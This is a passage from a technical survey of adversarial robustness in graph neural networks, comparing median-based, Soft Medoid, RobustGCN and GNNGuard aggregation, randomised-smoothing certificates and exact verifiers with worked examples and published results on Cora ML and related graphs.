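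That formula also can't hold for the Soft Medoid in general, since it doesn't include the temperature. If all the genuine inputs coincide, the formula gives a maximum shift of zero, yet false inputs at a moderate distance still have some weight at any positive temperature and move the estimate. The derivation works for the exact geometric median, but it relies on an inequality that the Soft Medoid satisfies only in the limit of infinitely distant false inputs. That is enough to establish the breakdown point but not to bound the shift.

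### Messages in a real graph are bounded anyway

A graph with a fixed set of nodes has only finitely many possible sets of edges. If the features and the trained network are also fixed, the largest shift an evasion attack can cause is therefore finite for every aggregation rule, including the plain mean. This is easy to see in PPRGo, where edge changes can't alter the messages and a weighted mean of the messages always stays inside their convex hull. A finite bound alone is therefore no reason to prefer a median.

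False messages can shift either the mean or the median more, depending on their values. In the running example, two extreme false messages at −4 move the mean by 1.43 and the median by 0.10, while two mild ones at 0.7 move the mean by 0.09 and the median again by 0.10.

Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial edges "are, of course, not unbounded", but they expect a strong attack to pick neighbours whose features or embeddings differ greatly from the target's. They analyse unbounded outliers as a theoretical worst case and test bounded ones in experiments. Their expectation is reasonable for an attack on a network that aggregates with a mean, but an attacker who knows that the network discounts distant messages has good reason to choose closer neighbours.

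### Genuine neighbours of the wrong class

Breakdown theory assumes that the clean inputs are correct. When most inputs are clean, the median stays within the range of the clean values, but this protects the predicted class only if that whole range lies on the right side of the decision boundary. On Cora ML, one edge in five joins papers of different classes. If each edge had this chance independently, only $0.8^4\approx41\%$ of nodes with four neighbours would have all four in their own class.

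Suppose a node's own message is 1.0 and its four neighbours send 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.0, so the median is 0.9. An attacker who adds two neighbours with messages of −1.0 lowers the median to −0.9 and flips the class. Neither added message is an outlier, and the new median is still within the range of the clean messages. To break the median, meaning to move it arbitrarily far, the attacker would have had to add five neighbours.

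The attacker can also succeed here by deleting neighbours. Removing the two that send 1.1 and 0.9 leaves the messages 1.0, −0.9 and −1.0, whose median is again −0.9. This attack adds no messages, so an estimator designed to filter out false ones has none to remove.

Geisler and colleagues found that, for an equal budget, adding a few outliers did more damage than removing good edges, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' exhaustive search on GCNs. Insertions are clearly the larger threat to a mean, but it is less clear whether the margin stays the same once the aggregation discounts outliers.

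### Counting the clean majority

Breaking an unweighted median at a node of degree $d$ takes at least $d+1$ changes to the node's edges, because each insertion or deletion reduces the margin by which genuine inputs outnumber inserted ones by one. If an attacker can change only $d$ edges, the genuine inputs therefore keep a majority of at least one.

If a model using an unweighted median misclassifies a node under a direct attack with a budget of at most $d$, the median has not broken down at that node. The error must have another cause, such as a small margin, a mixed neighbourhood or a finite shift large enough to change the prediction. For weighted estimators, the number of false inputs is only a guide to breakdown, because false inputs can carry more weight than genuine ones.

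The conclusion is probably the same for the direct attack on the Soft Median with PPRGo, which uses PageRank weights. If the random walk stops with probability 0.15 before each step, at most 85% of the weight is on nodes other than the target. Ignoring walks that return to the target, about 42% of the total weight is then on nodes reached through false edges when the budget equals the target's degree, and 17% when the budget is 25% of the degree. Even at the smaller budget, the attack changed the predicted class of 20.8% of targets on Cora ML.

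In a global attack, by contrast, the attacker can concentrate the budget on some nodes. On Geisler and colleagues' Cora ML graph, which has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, a budget of 10% allows 798 edge insertions, which have 1,596 ends in total. Breaking an unweighted median at a node with four neighbours takes five of these ends, so the attacker could break about 320 such nodes, or 11% of the graph. A node with one neighbour takes only two. Some of the accuracy lost to a global attack may therefore come from actual breakdown.

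### Two layers and changing weights

In a two-layer network, the second layer aggregates vectors that the attack may have changed in the first. For example, if a target and its four neighbours each aggregate the clean messages 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with no weight matrices or nonlinearities, every first-layer median is 1.0. Four false edges at the target, with messages of −4, lower its median to 0.8. In the second layer, the target aggregates four values of −4, four of 1.0 and its own 0.8. The median is 0.8, the target's own value, which the attack had already shifted in the first layer.

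The attacker could instead add one false edge at each of the four neighbours. Each neighbour's median falls to 0.95, and so does the target's in the second layer. The shift is small, but four of the five second-layer inputs have changed, so a guarantee that assumes a majority of unchanged inputs no longer applies directly. The first layer's bound still limits how far those inputs can move, so the final shift remains finite as long as every relevant node keeps a clean majority, although the limit on that shift may grow with each layer.

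Graph diffusion complicates the count further. The weighted guarantee holds only if the false inputs have less total weight than the genuine ones, and an attack changes both sets of weights. By the same rough estimate as before, an attacker who only adds edges at the target needs about 1.43 times its degree to put half of the weight on nodes reached through false edges. But if the target has only one neighbour, $u$, every walk that leaves the target passes through $u$, so an attacker can bring false messages into the target's sample by adding edges at $u$, without changing the target's own edges. Keeping only the $k$ largest weights could also help the attacker if the genuine weight is spread over many distant nodes and the false weight is concentrated on a few.

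In their 2021 paper, Geisler and colleagues call the breakdown point a well-established indicator of robustness but acknowledge that it "does not prove adversarial robustness". They warn that their defense, like most, can provide a false sense of security, and recommend testing each application with adversarial attacks and, where possible, robustness certificates.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a classifier without any analysis of its aggregation. It replaces the network $f$ with a vote over random variations $\phi(G)$ of the graph $G$:

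$$g(G)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(\phi(G))=c\big)$$

In practice, one samples many variations of the graph, classifies the node in each, and returns the most common class. If the vote is one-sided enough, a small change to the graph can't overturn it, because the variations of the original graph overlap with those of the attacked graph.

In the simplest case, the noise only adds edges, and it adds each missing edge with probability 0.001. Suppose an attacker inserts an edge $e$. Every variation of the attacked graph then contains $e$, and the other edges are as random as before, so these variations have the same distribution as the 0.1% of clean-graph variations that contain $e$. If $f$ misclassifies the node in a share $q$ of all clean variations, it does so in at most $q/0.001$ of those with $e$. The correct class therefore keeps its majority if $q$ is below 0.05%. This holds for any single inserted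 edge.

When noise both adds and deletes edges, the calculation uses the ratio between each noisy graph's probability under the clean graph and its probability under the attacked one. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) describes dividing the noisy graphs into regions where this ratio is constant. If the attack changes only edges, there is one more region than there are changed edges. In the worst case, the model's errors fall in the regions whose probability the attack increases by the largest factor.

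Geisler and colleagues used a version for sparse graphs that Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann introduced in 2020. It deletes each existing edge with probability 0.4 and adds each missing one with probability 0.001. On their Cora ML graph, an average variation loses about 3,200 of the 7,981 edges and gains about 3,900. If both probabilities were 1%, it would lose 80 and gain 39,000. They sampled 10,000 variations and set the significance level at 5%, so each certificate is a statistical guarantee rather than an absolute one.

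To compare models, they add up certified accuracy over many budgets. Let $R(r_a,r_d)$ be the share of nodes that the vote classifies correctly and provably keeps in the same class under any $r_a$ insertions and $r_d$ deletions. The accumulated-certificate score is

$$AC=\sum_{r_a,r_d}R(r_a,r_d)-R(0,0)$$

Subtracting $R(0,0)$ removes the vote's ordinary accuracy. The score is a sum of shares over different budgets, so a score of 5 does not mean that a node withstands five changes.

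### Certified robustness on Cora ML

The table gives the score for noise that adds and deletes edges, noise that only adds them, and noise that only deletes them. The average radius is the mean number of insertions that the certificate covers, over correctly classified nodes. Accuracy is the network's accuracy without smoothing.

| Model | Both | Insertions | Deletions | Average radius for insertions | Accuracy |
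|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.84 | 0.21 | 4.42 | 0.25 | 0.823 |
| GCN with diffusion | 1.98 | 0.20 | 4.33 | 0.25 | 0.835 |
| APPNP | 3.37 | 0.39 | 4.61 | 0.47 | 0.841 |
| RobustGCN | 1.46 | 0.12 | 3.99 | 0.15 | 0.793 |
| SVD | 0.84 | 0.08 | 2.39 | 0.11 | 0.772 |
| Jaccard | 0.86 | 0.01 | 4.39 | 0.02 | 0.775 |
| Soft Medoid, T = 50, no diffusion | 1.86 | 0.21 | 4.44 | 0.25 | 0.823 |
| Coordinate-wise median with diffusion | 2.38 | 0.32 | 4.61 | 0.41 | 0.801 |
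| Medoid with diffusion | 4.05 | 0.51 | 4.62 | 0.73 | 0.724 |
| Soft Medoid, T = 1, with diffusion | 4.31 | 0.52 | 4.71 | 0.66 | 0.823 |
| Soft Medoid, T = 0.2, with diffusion | 5.60 | 0.66 | 4.91 | 0.89 | 0.770 |

The Soft Medoid at $T=0.2$ scored three times as high as the GCN, and most of the improvement was on insertions. It scored 4.69 on Citeseer, compared with 1.24 for a GCN, and 6.07 on PubMed, compared with 3.23. At $T=1$, it more than doubled the GCN's score on Cora ML with no loss of accuracy.

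The average radius was 0.89 insertions, and the test could not have certified more than one. With noise that only adds edges, a certificate for two insertions requires an error rate below one in two million. Even 10,000 samples without an error can only show that the rate is below roughly 0.03%. The insertion score is therefore the share of all nodes that the vote classifies correctly and provably protects against any single insertion. It rose from 21% for the GCN to 66% for the Soft Medoid. That is a large gain, but breaking an unweighted median at a node with four neighbours takes five insertions, and the certificates provide no evidence for or against robustness to more than one.

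The breakdown point also predicts the scores poorly. The last five models in the table all use estimators with the highest possible breakdown point, yet their scores range from 1.86 to 5.60. APPNP, which has no robust estimator, scored higher than the coordinate-wise median with diffusion and was more accurate. It classifies each node from its own features and then averages the class scores with personalised PageRank weights, much as PPRGo does.

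The Soft Medoid's score of 1.86 without diffusion is weak evidence about the estimator itself, because at $T=50$ the estimator is close to a weighted mean.

The type of noise may favour robust estimators. When the noise adds and deletes edges, about 45% of the edges in an average variation are random additions. Their messages come from nodes all over the graph, so they are probably scattered and easier to filter out than an attacker's coordinated messages. The certificate remains valid because its worst case covers every attack within the radius, but a high score is direct evidence only that the network tolerates random edges well.

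The certificate also applies only to the vote, not to the network inside it. Geisler and colleagues cite an argument by Jeremy Cohen and co-authors that only a network that withstands the noise can produce a robust vote, and they expect networks with better certificates to be more robust themselves. This is plausible, but it does not guarantee that the network is robust on its own. The attacked graph without noise is only one of an enormous number of possible variations, and the network could misclassify a node on that graph while classifying it correctly on almost all the others. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the vote, which takes thousands of network evaluations instead of one. In 2021, Geisler and colleagues suggested that even sparse smoothing might be too slow for their largest graphs.

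### Later certificates

Geisler and colleagues repeated the smoothing test with the Soft Median in their 2021 paper. With diffusion, the Soft Median scored 5.7 on Cora ML, compared with 5.5 for a newly trained Soft Medoid and 1.84 for a GCN. On Citeseer, the three scored 4.43, 3.64 and 1.24. The Soft Median network was also slightly more accurate than the GCN on both graphs (0.833 against 0.823 on Cora ML). They again note that the defense has no guarantee of adversarial robustness without the smoothing.

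*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) uses the structure of message passing to obtain certificates against attackers who control whole nodes. It randomly deletes edges and replaces the features of some nodes with a fixed placeholder. Either change can stop a false message before it reaches the target, whereas a robust estimator receives the message and is designed to limit its influence. The smoothing can be applied to any message-passing network, including one with robust aggregation.

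*AuditVotes* (2025) distinguishes these methods from de-randomised smoothing, which divides the graph into fixed subgraphs and takes a vote over them. Because the subgraphs are fixed, there is no sampling error. If each change to the graph affects only one subgraph, it can alter at most one vote, and the winning class's lead determines how many changes the prediction withstands. But each vote uses only part of the graph, so accuracy still trades off against certified robustness.

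### Exact verification

An exact verifier analyzes the network itself to determine whether any permitted change to the graph can alter a prediction. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents one such verifier, GNNev. It represents each edge the attacker may change as a yes-or-no variable, writes the network's layers as constraints, and uses a solver to search for a graph on which the network predicts a different class. If no such graph exists, the prediction is provably robust. To save time, GNNev starts with the last layer and adds earlier ones only if it has not found a proof.

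GNNev supports sum, maximum and mean aggregation. Liu and colleagues found that three-layer networks were more vulnerable with mean aggregation than with the other two. This held for edge deletions on Cora, Citeseer and the fraud-detection graph Amazon, and for edge insertions on Amazon. The insertion tests were narrow because the attacker could choose only from a random sample of one missing edge per node. Allowing every missing edge would have made the problem much harder to solve.

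Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, give reason to doubt that the mean is generally worse. Their tool, RobLight, computes upper and lower bounds on each node's vector over all permitted graphs. If the bounds don't settle the question, it fixes one uncertain edge as present or absent and tries again. This was fast enough for four-layer networks. They checked every node with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions, and the table gives the share of these checks in which RobLight proved the prediction robust:

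| Graph | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 63.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| Citeseer | 77.1% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Cornell | 44.7% | 53.3% | 60.1% |
| Texas | 41.7% | 74.9% | 56.3% |
| Wisconsin | 64.2% | 72.4% | 63.0% |

On Cora and Citeseer, the mean did about as well as the sum. On Cornell and Texas, two small graphs whose edges are only loosely related to the classes, the mean did much better. The two studies used networks of different depths and trained them separately, so the ranking probably depends on the particular networks as well as on the aggregation. A single extreme input can move a sum, a maximum or a mean without limit, so all three have the same breakdown point, and it can't explain these differences.

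RobLight also found exactly how many deletions each prediction withstands. For mean aggregation on Cora, 53% of the 2,708 nodes kept their class under every possible set of deletions, but a single deletion could change the class of 20%. Three or fewer deletions were enough for 86% of the nodes whose class could be changed this way. An attacker can therefore change many predictions without adding false messages.

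Neither tool supports medians, medoids or their soft versions. The coordinate-wise median would probably suit RobLight's method, because raising an input never lowers the median, so bounds on the inputs give bounds on the output. Such a verifier could prove that a particular node keeps its class under a given budget, which the breakdown point can't do.

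## Weighting neighbours by variance or similarity

A median or a Soft Medoid identifies suspicious neighbours only from the spread of the messages, so it fails once most of the messages are false. RobustGCN and GNNGuard keep the weighted sum of a GCN but use additional information to change its weights. RobustGCN gives less weight to neighbours whose representations are uncertain, and GNNGuard gives less to neighbours whose features differ from those of the receiving node.

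### Gaussian representations in RobustGCN

*Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced RobustGCN. It gives each node a vector of means $\mu$ and a vector of variances $\sigma$ (not standard deviations, despite the symbol), so that every hidden coordinate is a normal distribution instead of a number. Attackers tend to link nodes from different communities. Zhu and colleagues expected the network to assign higher variance to nodes with such abnormal links, which would reduce those nodes' influence on others.

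The first layer computes both vectors from the node's own features $x_v$, without using any edges:

$$\mu_v^{(1)}=\rho\left(x_vW_\mu^{(0)}\right),\qquad \sigma_v^{(1)}=\rho\left(x_vW_\sigma^{(0)}\right)$$

The activation $\rho$ is ELU for the means, which allows negative values, and ReLU for the variances, which does not.

Later layers use the fact that a weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal. With weights $w_u$, its mean is $\sum_u w_u\mu_u$ and its variance is $\sum_u w_u^2\sigma_u$. Neighbours in a graph often share neighbours of their own, so their representations are not independent, but Zhu and colleagues assume independence to keep the computation tractable.

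Each neighbour also gets a weight $\alpha_u=\exp(-\gamma\sigma_u)$, computed separately for every coordinate. The full update is

$$\mu_v^{(l+1)}=\rho\left(\sum_{u}\frac{\mu_u^{(l)}\odot\alpha_u^{(l)}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\tilde d_u}}\,W_\mu^{(l)}\right),\qquad
\sigma_v^{(l+1)}=\rho\left(\sum_{u}\frac{\sigma_u^{(l)}\odot\alpha_u^{(l)}\odot\alpha_u^{(l)}}{\tilde d_v\tilde d_u}\,W_\sigma^{(l)}\right)$$

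where the sums run over $v$ and its neighbours and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. At $\gamma=1$, the value Zhu and colleagues used, a variance of 0 gives a weight of 1, a variance of 1 gives 0.37 and a variance of 3 gives 0.05. The formula does not rescale the weights afterwards, so a neighbourhood of uncertain nodes produces a small aggregate.

After the last layer, the network draws a random sample from each node's distribution and turns it into class probabilities. It computes the sample as $z_v=\mu_v+\varepsilon\odot\sqrt{\sigma_v}$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Because all the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, gradients can flow through the means and variances.

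The training loss includes a penalty on the first layer, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each node's distribution and a standard normal one. For a single coordinate this is

$$\tfrac12\left(\sigma+\mu^2-1-\ln\sigma\right)$$

The penalty is zero only at $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and it grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. Without it, the network could presumably shrink all its variances to almost nothing and behave like an ordinary GCN. The penalty also discourages extreme means. At a variance of 1, it is 8 for a mean of −4 and 0.5 for a mean of 1. But its coefficient in the loss is only 0.0005.

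### Variance and disagreement

A robust estimator discounts a message that is far from the others, but RobustGCN weights each message only by the neighbour's own variance. A typical paper on neural networks therefore gets the same weight $\alpha$ whether its neighbour is another paper on neural networks or a paper on genetic algorithms that an attacker has linked it to.

The running example shows what this means for an attacker. Suppose the five genuine messages, from 0.8 to 1.2, all have a variance of 1. With $\gamma=1$ and equal degrees, their weighted sum is 1.84. The false messages are at −4, as before:

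| False messages at −4 | Their variance | Weighted sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 3 | 1.44 | correct |
| two | 1 | −1.10 | wrong |
| one | 1 | 0.37 | correct |
| one | 0.5 | −0.59 | wrong |

With equal variances, RobustGCN gives the same class as the plain mean. The defense helps if the false neighbours have higher variance than the genuine ones and hurts if they have lower variance. Here, one false message could not change the class given by the plain mean, but it changes RobustGCN's if its variance is at least 0.23 below that of the genuine messages.

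Zhu and colleagues do not discuss a breakdown point, but one follows from their formula. If an attacker keeps a neighbour's variance fixed and adds $c$ to its mean, the aggregate shifts by $c$ times a fixed positive weight. One input can therefore move the aggregate any distance, so the breakdown point is $1/n$, the same as for mean aggregation.

The receiving node's variance does not register disagreement either, because the formula for $\sigma_v^{(l+1)}$ contains no means. It would give the same result for seven messages near 1.0 as for five near 1.0 and two at −4. Adding edges can even make a node look more certain, since the variance of an average falls as the number of inputs grows. The squared weights strengthen this effect. At $\gamma=1$, a neighbour contributes in proportion to $\sigma e^{-2\sigma}$, which is never more than 0.18. Five equally weighted inputs with a variance of 1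 give a total of 0.027. With two more inputs, the total is at most 0.021, whatever the new inputs' means and variances. (These figures are before the learned matrix $W_\sigma$, which could change the picture.)

It is therefore unclear why false neighbours should have high variances. Training probably gives high variance to features that are weakly related to a node's class, because the random sampling at the output penalises uncertainty where the label is clear. But the most damaging false neighbours are those that clearly belong to the wrong class, and these may well have low variances.

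### RobustGCN's original results

Zhu and colleagues compared RobustGCN with a GCN and with GAT, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On clean graphs the three were close:

| Graph | GCN | GAT | RobustGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.5% | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Citeseer | 70.9% | 72.5% | 71.2% |
| PubMed | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.1% |

Zhu and colleagues then ran three kinds of attack. The first added random edges before training, equal to 10% to 100% of the original number. The second, RL-S2V, used reinforcement learning to choose edges at the target after training. The third was Nettack, used as a poisoning attack both on the target's own edges and on edges elsewhere. RobustGCN was more accurate than both other networks throughout, though these results were published only as curves.

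The attacks targeted all test nodes with more than ten neighbours, except on PubMed, where they targeted a random tenth of them. The plots for direct Nettack attacks stop at five changes because all three networks were performing badly by then. Five insertions at a node with 11 neighbours make up 29% of its 17 inputs, counting the node itself, so a median would not have come close to breaking down.

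One of two further experiments on the mechanism added random false edges to Cora. Every positive $\gamma$ tested did better than $\gamma=0$, and the gap widened with the number of false edges. This is reasonable evidence that the weights help against noise, perhaps by suppressing uninformative coordinates. It is weaker evidence that they help against attacks, since random edges do not favour neighbours with low variance.

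In the other experiment, the first-layer variances of attacked nodes rose with the number of changes Nettack made. Zhu and colleagues took this as confirmation that the variances absorb the attack's effects. But in their equations, these variances depend only on a node's features and the learned weights, and the attack changed only edges. If the experiment followed the equations, the rise must have come from retraining the network on the attacked graph, not from messages from false neighbours.

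### RobustGCN in code

The released code differs slightly from the paper's equations. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues describe it as a "sample implementation", and Mujkanovic and colleagues list the differences. In the paper, a layer weights the neighbours, aggregates them, and then applies the learned matrix and activation. The code applies the matrix and activation first, computes the weights from the resulting variances, and aggregates last. It also uses the raw features as both the initial means and the initial variances.

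As a result, every layer in the code aggregates over neighbours. The paper's algorithm, taken literally, does not aggregate in its first layer, so a two-layer network would use only a node's direct neighbours. In the code, the network also uses nodes two edges away, which gives an attacker more places to add edges. The popular DeepRobust library matches the released code, so many published results for "RobustGCN" probably come from this version. A third variant, GreatX's *Source code for graphwar.nn.layers.robust_conv*, adds bias terms and applies ReLU to the means as well, so its messages can't be negative.

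RobustGCN did less well in later comparisons than in the original one. In the transfer test on Cora ML described earlier, for example, it barely beat the GCN.

### Similarity weights in GNNGuard

GNNGuard does compare nodes with each other. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, start from the finding that the most damaging attacks add edges between nodes with different features and labels. Their method can modify the aggregation of almost any graph network. In each layer $k$, it computes the cosine similarity between the vectors at the two ends of every edge:

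$$s_{uv}^k=\frac{h_u^k\cdot h_v^k}{\lVert h_u^k\rVert\,\lVert h_v^k\rVert}$$

In the first layer, these are the raw features. If two papers each contain 20 distinct words and share two of them, their similarity is 2/20, or 0.1.

The next step turns similarities into weights for the receiving node $u$. Let $N_u$ be the number of neighbours with a nonzero similarity. Then

$$\alpha_{uv}^k=\frac{s_{uv}^k}{\sum_{w\in N(u)}s_{uw}^k}\cdot\frac{N_u}{N_u+1}\quad(v\neq u),\qquad \alpha_{uu}^k=\frac{1}{N_u+1}$$

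Suppose a node has four neighbours with similarities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The three similar neighbours get a weight of 0.25 each, the dissimilar one gets 0.05, and the node's own message gets 0.2.

GNNGuard then prunes edges. An edge has two weights, $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$, which usually differ because each node normalises over its own neighbours. A small learned function combines the two into a score between 0 and 1, and the method sets the weight to zero if the score is below a threshold $P_0$. It does not rescale the remaining weights.

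Finally, each layer keeps part of the previous layer's weights:

$$\omega_{uv}^k=\beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1}+(1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^k$$

Here $\hat\alpha$ is the weight after pruning, and the network learns $\beta$, which lies between 0 and 1. In the first layer $\beta$ is 0. If an edge has a weight of 0.25 in the first layer and GNNGuard prunes it in the second, its second-layer weight is still 0.125 when $\beta=0.5$. Zhang and Zitnik added this memory because pruning many edges at once can destabilise training.

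### The released GNNGuard

Mujkanovic and colleagues report that the released code switches off the learned pruning. Instead, the code removes every edge whose similarity is below 0.1 and normalises the similarities of the remaining neighbours. The weight of a removed neighbour therefore goes to the others, whereas in the paper it is not redistributed.

The code also applies an exponential to the normalised weights. Since these weights lie between 0 and 1, their exponentials lie between 1 and $e\approx2.72$. At this stage, no surviving neighbour can count for more than 2.72 times as much as another. In the example with similarities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights before the last steps are 1.37 for each similar neighbour and 1.06 for the dissimilar one. The dissimilar neighbour has 78% of the weight of a similar one, compared with 20% under the paper's formula. In practice, the released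 GNNGuard mostly filters out neighbours and then takes something close to a plain mean of the rest.

The version in GRB, a library for testing the robustness of graph models, also uses the 0.1 cut-off and the exponential. It leaves the learned pruning off by default and has no memory across layers.

### GNNGuard's original results

Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard with five types of graph network on four graphs: Cora, Citeseer, arXiv, and a graph of interacting proteins in which the task is to predict diseases. All the attacks were poisoning attacks. For direct attacks, Nettack could change as many edges as the target had neighbours. The accuracies on the targets, in percent, were as follows when the underlying network was a GCN:

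| Graph | No defense | Jaccard | RobustGCN | SVD | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25.0 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| Citeseer | 17.5 | 43.5 | 23.0 | 61.5 | 72.0 |
| arXiv | 23.5 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
| Proteins | 21.5 | 34.0 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 43.0 |

GNNGuard was the best defense on every graph. RobustGCN did slightly worse than no defense on Cora, and Zhang and Zitnik suggest that its Gaussian layers can't absorb the effect of so many false edges around one node.

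They also write that GNNGuard restored accuracy to about its level without an attack, which overstates the results. On arXiv and the protein graph, the GCN's accuracy without an attack was 66.7% and 68.2%, far above GNNGuard's results. Even on Cora, the 82.6% they give for the unattacked GCN appears to be its accuracy over the whole test set. The 40 targets were nodes that the model had classified correctly, so GNNGuard's accuracy on them should be compared with something close to 100%. This difference in test nodes would also explain why GIN, another network, scored higher on Citeseer with GNNGuard under attack (75.5%) than GIN alone did without an attack (72.5%).

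Attacks on the edges of the target's neighbours were weaker. On Cora they reduced GIN's accuracy on the targets to 52.5%, and GNNGuard raised it to 77.5%. Against Metattack, with a budget of 20% of all edges, GNNGuard raised GIN's accuracy on Cora from 58.8% to 72.2%. The simpler Jaccard filter reached 70.2%, so filtering by feature similarity alone gave most of the benefit in this test.

The benefit grew with the size of the attack. On Cora with a GCN, Metattack gave these results:

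| Share of edges changed | No defense | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| 10% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| 15% | 65.1% | 73.9% |
| 20% | 57.8% | 71.4% |
| 25% | 53.1% | 72.9% |

GNNGuard's accuracy hardly changed from 10% upwards, probably because most of the additional false edges joined papers with little vocabulary in common, and the filter removed them.

Zhang and Zitnik removed the components one at a time on arXiv under the direct attack. With a GCN, removing pruning lowered accuracy from 42.5% to 35.0%, while removing the memory lowered it only to 40.5%. Since the released code replaces the learned pruning with a fixed cut-off, it is unclear which kind of pruning this experiment tested.

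One of their cases shows the method at work on a single node. A paper about a peer-to-peer network architecture had four citation links to other papers on internet technology, and Nettack added four false links to papers on artificial intelligence. GIN then classified the paper as artificial intelligence. With GNNGuard, retrained on the same attacked graph, it gave the correct topic with a probability of 0.489, compared with 0.536 before the attack. (Four false links would not have broken a median at this node either.)

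### How many false neighbours GNNGuard withstands

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, not on their lengths. If an attacker lengthens a false neighbour's vector without changing its direction, the neighbour's weight stays the same and its effect on the sum grows in proportion to the vector's length. This works for any direction that has a positive similarity and survives the pruning. GNNGuard's breakdown point is therefore also $1/n$, although Zhang and Zitnik do not calculate one.

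This result matters less in practice than it seems to, because a binary word vector's length is the square root of the number of words it contains. Making the vector ten times as long would require a hundred times as many words. It would be more useful to know how many false neighbours of ordinary length an attacker needs.

Suppose a node and its four genuine neighbours all have the vector (1, 0), and the node keeps its class as long as the first coordinate of the aggregate is larger than the second. The attacker may add neighbours whose vectors have length 1 and no negative coordinates. Against a mean or a median, the best choice is (0, 1). GNNGuard ignores such neighbours because their similarity to the target node is zero, so the attacker has to use vectors that point partly in the target's direction, which do less damage.

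In a more difficult version for the defender, every paper also contains common words that say nothing about its class. The genuine vectors are now (1, 0, 2) and the false ones (0, 1, 2), so their similarity to the target is 0.8. The number of false neighbours needed to change the class, ignoring learned pruning and differences in degree, is:

| Aggregation | Separate vocabularies | Many common words |
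|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 6 | 6 |
| GNNGuard, paper's formula | 22 | 7 |
| GNNGuard, released code | 7 | 6 |

With separate vocabularies, the paper's formula withstands 21 false neighbours against five genuine messages, far more than any median could tolerate. With common words, it loses almost all of this protection because overall similarity no longer indicates whether two papers share a class. The released code gives little protection in either column because its cut-off allows any neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of up to 84 degrees.

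GNNGuard can also give a single false neighbour more influence than a plain mean would. Suppose a short paper shares no words with any of its four genuine neighbours. GNNGuard gives all four a weight of zero, so the model uses only the paper's own features, as an MLP would. If an attacker adds one neighbour that shares a few words with the paper, $N_u$ is 1 and this neighbour gets half of the total weight. In the released code it gets 62% before the degree normalisation. A plain mean of the six messages would give it 17%. A rule that compared each neighbour with the centre of the neighbourhood might detect that the new one differed from the other four.

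The NeurIPS reviewers of *GNNGuard* (2020) described the method as heuristic and without theoretical guarantees, and pointed out that it relies on linked nodes being similar. One reviewer proposed an attack that gives priority to false edges between nodes with similar representations.

GNNGuard can work on graphs whose neighbours have different features if it uses another measure of similarity. Zhang and Zitnik tested this on synthetic graphs in which a node's class depends on its structural role. Instead of features, they compared counts of small subgraph patterns around each node. With these counts, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 71.5%. However, the user has to know which kind of similarity matters.

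### The case for reweighting

GNNGuard's advantage over a median is that it uses the node's own message as a reference point. An attacker who can change only edges can't alter a node's features, so in the first layer this reference is reliable however many false neighbours there are. The breakdown-point limit of one half holds for translation-equivariant estimators. GNNGuard is not translation-equivariant, because its weights depend on the angles between vectors, and adding a constant to every vector changes those angles.

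To see how much a reliable reference can help, suppose that in the running example the node's own message is 1.0 and each message $x$ gets the weight $e^{-|x-1.0|}$ in a weighted average. Ten false messages at −4, against the five genuine ones, would lower the estimate only to 0.93, while the median would be −4. Unlike cosine similarity, this weight falls with distance, so any fixed number of false neighbours could move the estimate only a limited amount, however extreme their messages. However, the node's own message may be unrepresentative of its class, and in later layers it already contains any false messages that reached the node in the first layer.

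RobustGCN weights each neighbour by its variance, without comparing it to a reference point or to the other neighbours. It therefore doesn't need most neighbours to be clean, but this helps only if false neighbours have higher variances than real ones.

In principle, the computation for both methods grows in proportion to the size of the graph. RobustGCN roughly doubles the work of a GCN by propagating a second set of vectors, and GNNGuard computes one similarity per edge. However, GRB's implementation of GNNGuard computes the similarity of every pair of nodes and then picks out those joined by an edge. Storing all these similarities for the arXiv graph would take about 115 GB at four bytes each.

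The best empirical evidence for reweighting is GNNGuard's performance under attacks computed on other models. It raised accuracy on Cora nodes attacked with Nettack from 25.0% to 70.5%, so it helps against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. The result is weaker evidence of robustness against attackers who do, because Nettack wasn't designed to choose similar neighbours. Attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues later designed for RobustGCN and GNNGuard removed most of these defences' apparent advantage.

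### GJDNet, a similarity filter from 2026

A later similarity filter is more adaptive. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate cut-off for each neighbourhood, using the mean or median of its similarities.

GJDNet first projects each node's features into several smaller spaces (three in the main experiments), which are meant to capture different reasons for a link. It scales every projected vector to length 1, so an attacker can't gain influence through long vectors at this stage. In each space it computes the cosine similarities between a node and its neighbours. If their mean is below their median, a few very dissimilar neighbours have probably pulled it down, and GJDNet uses the median as its reference value $\tau$. Otherwise it uses the mean. It then keeps a neighbour with similarity $S$ only if

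$$|S-\tau|<\varepsilon$$

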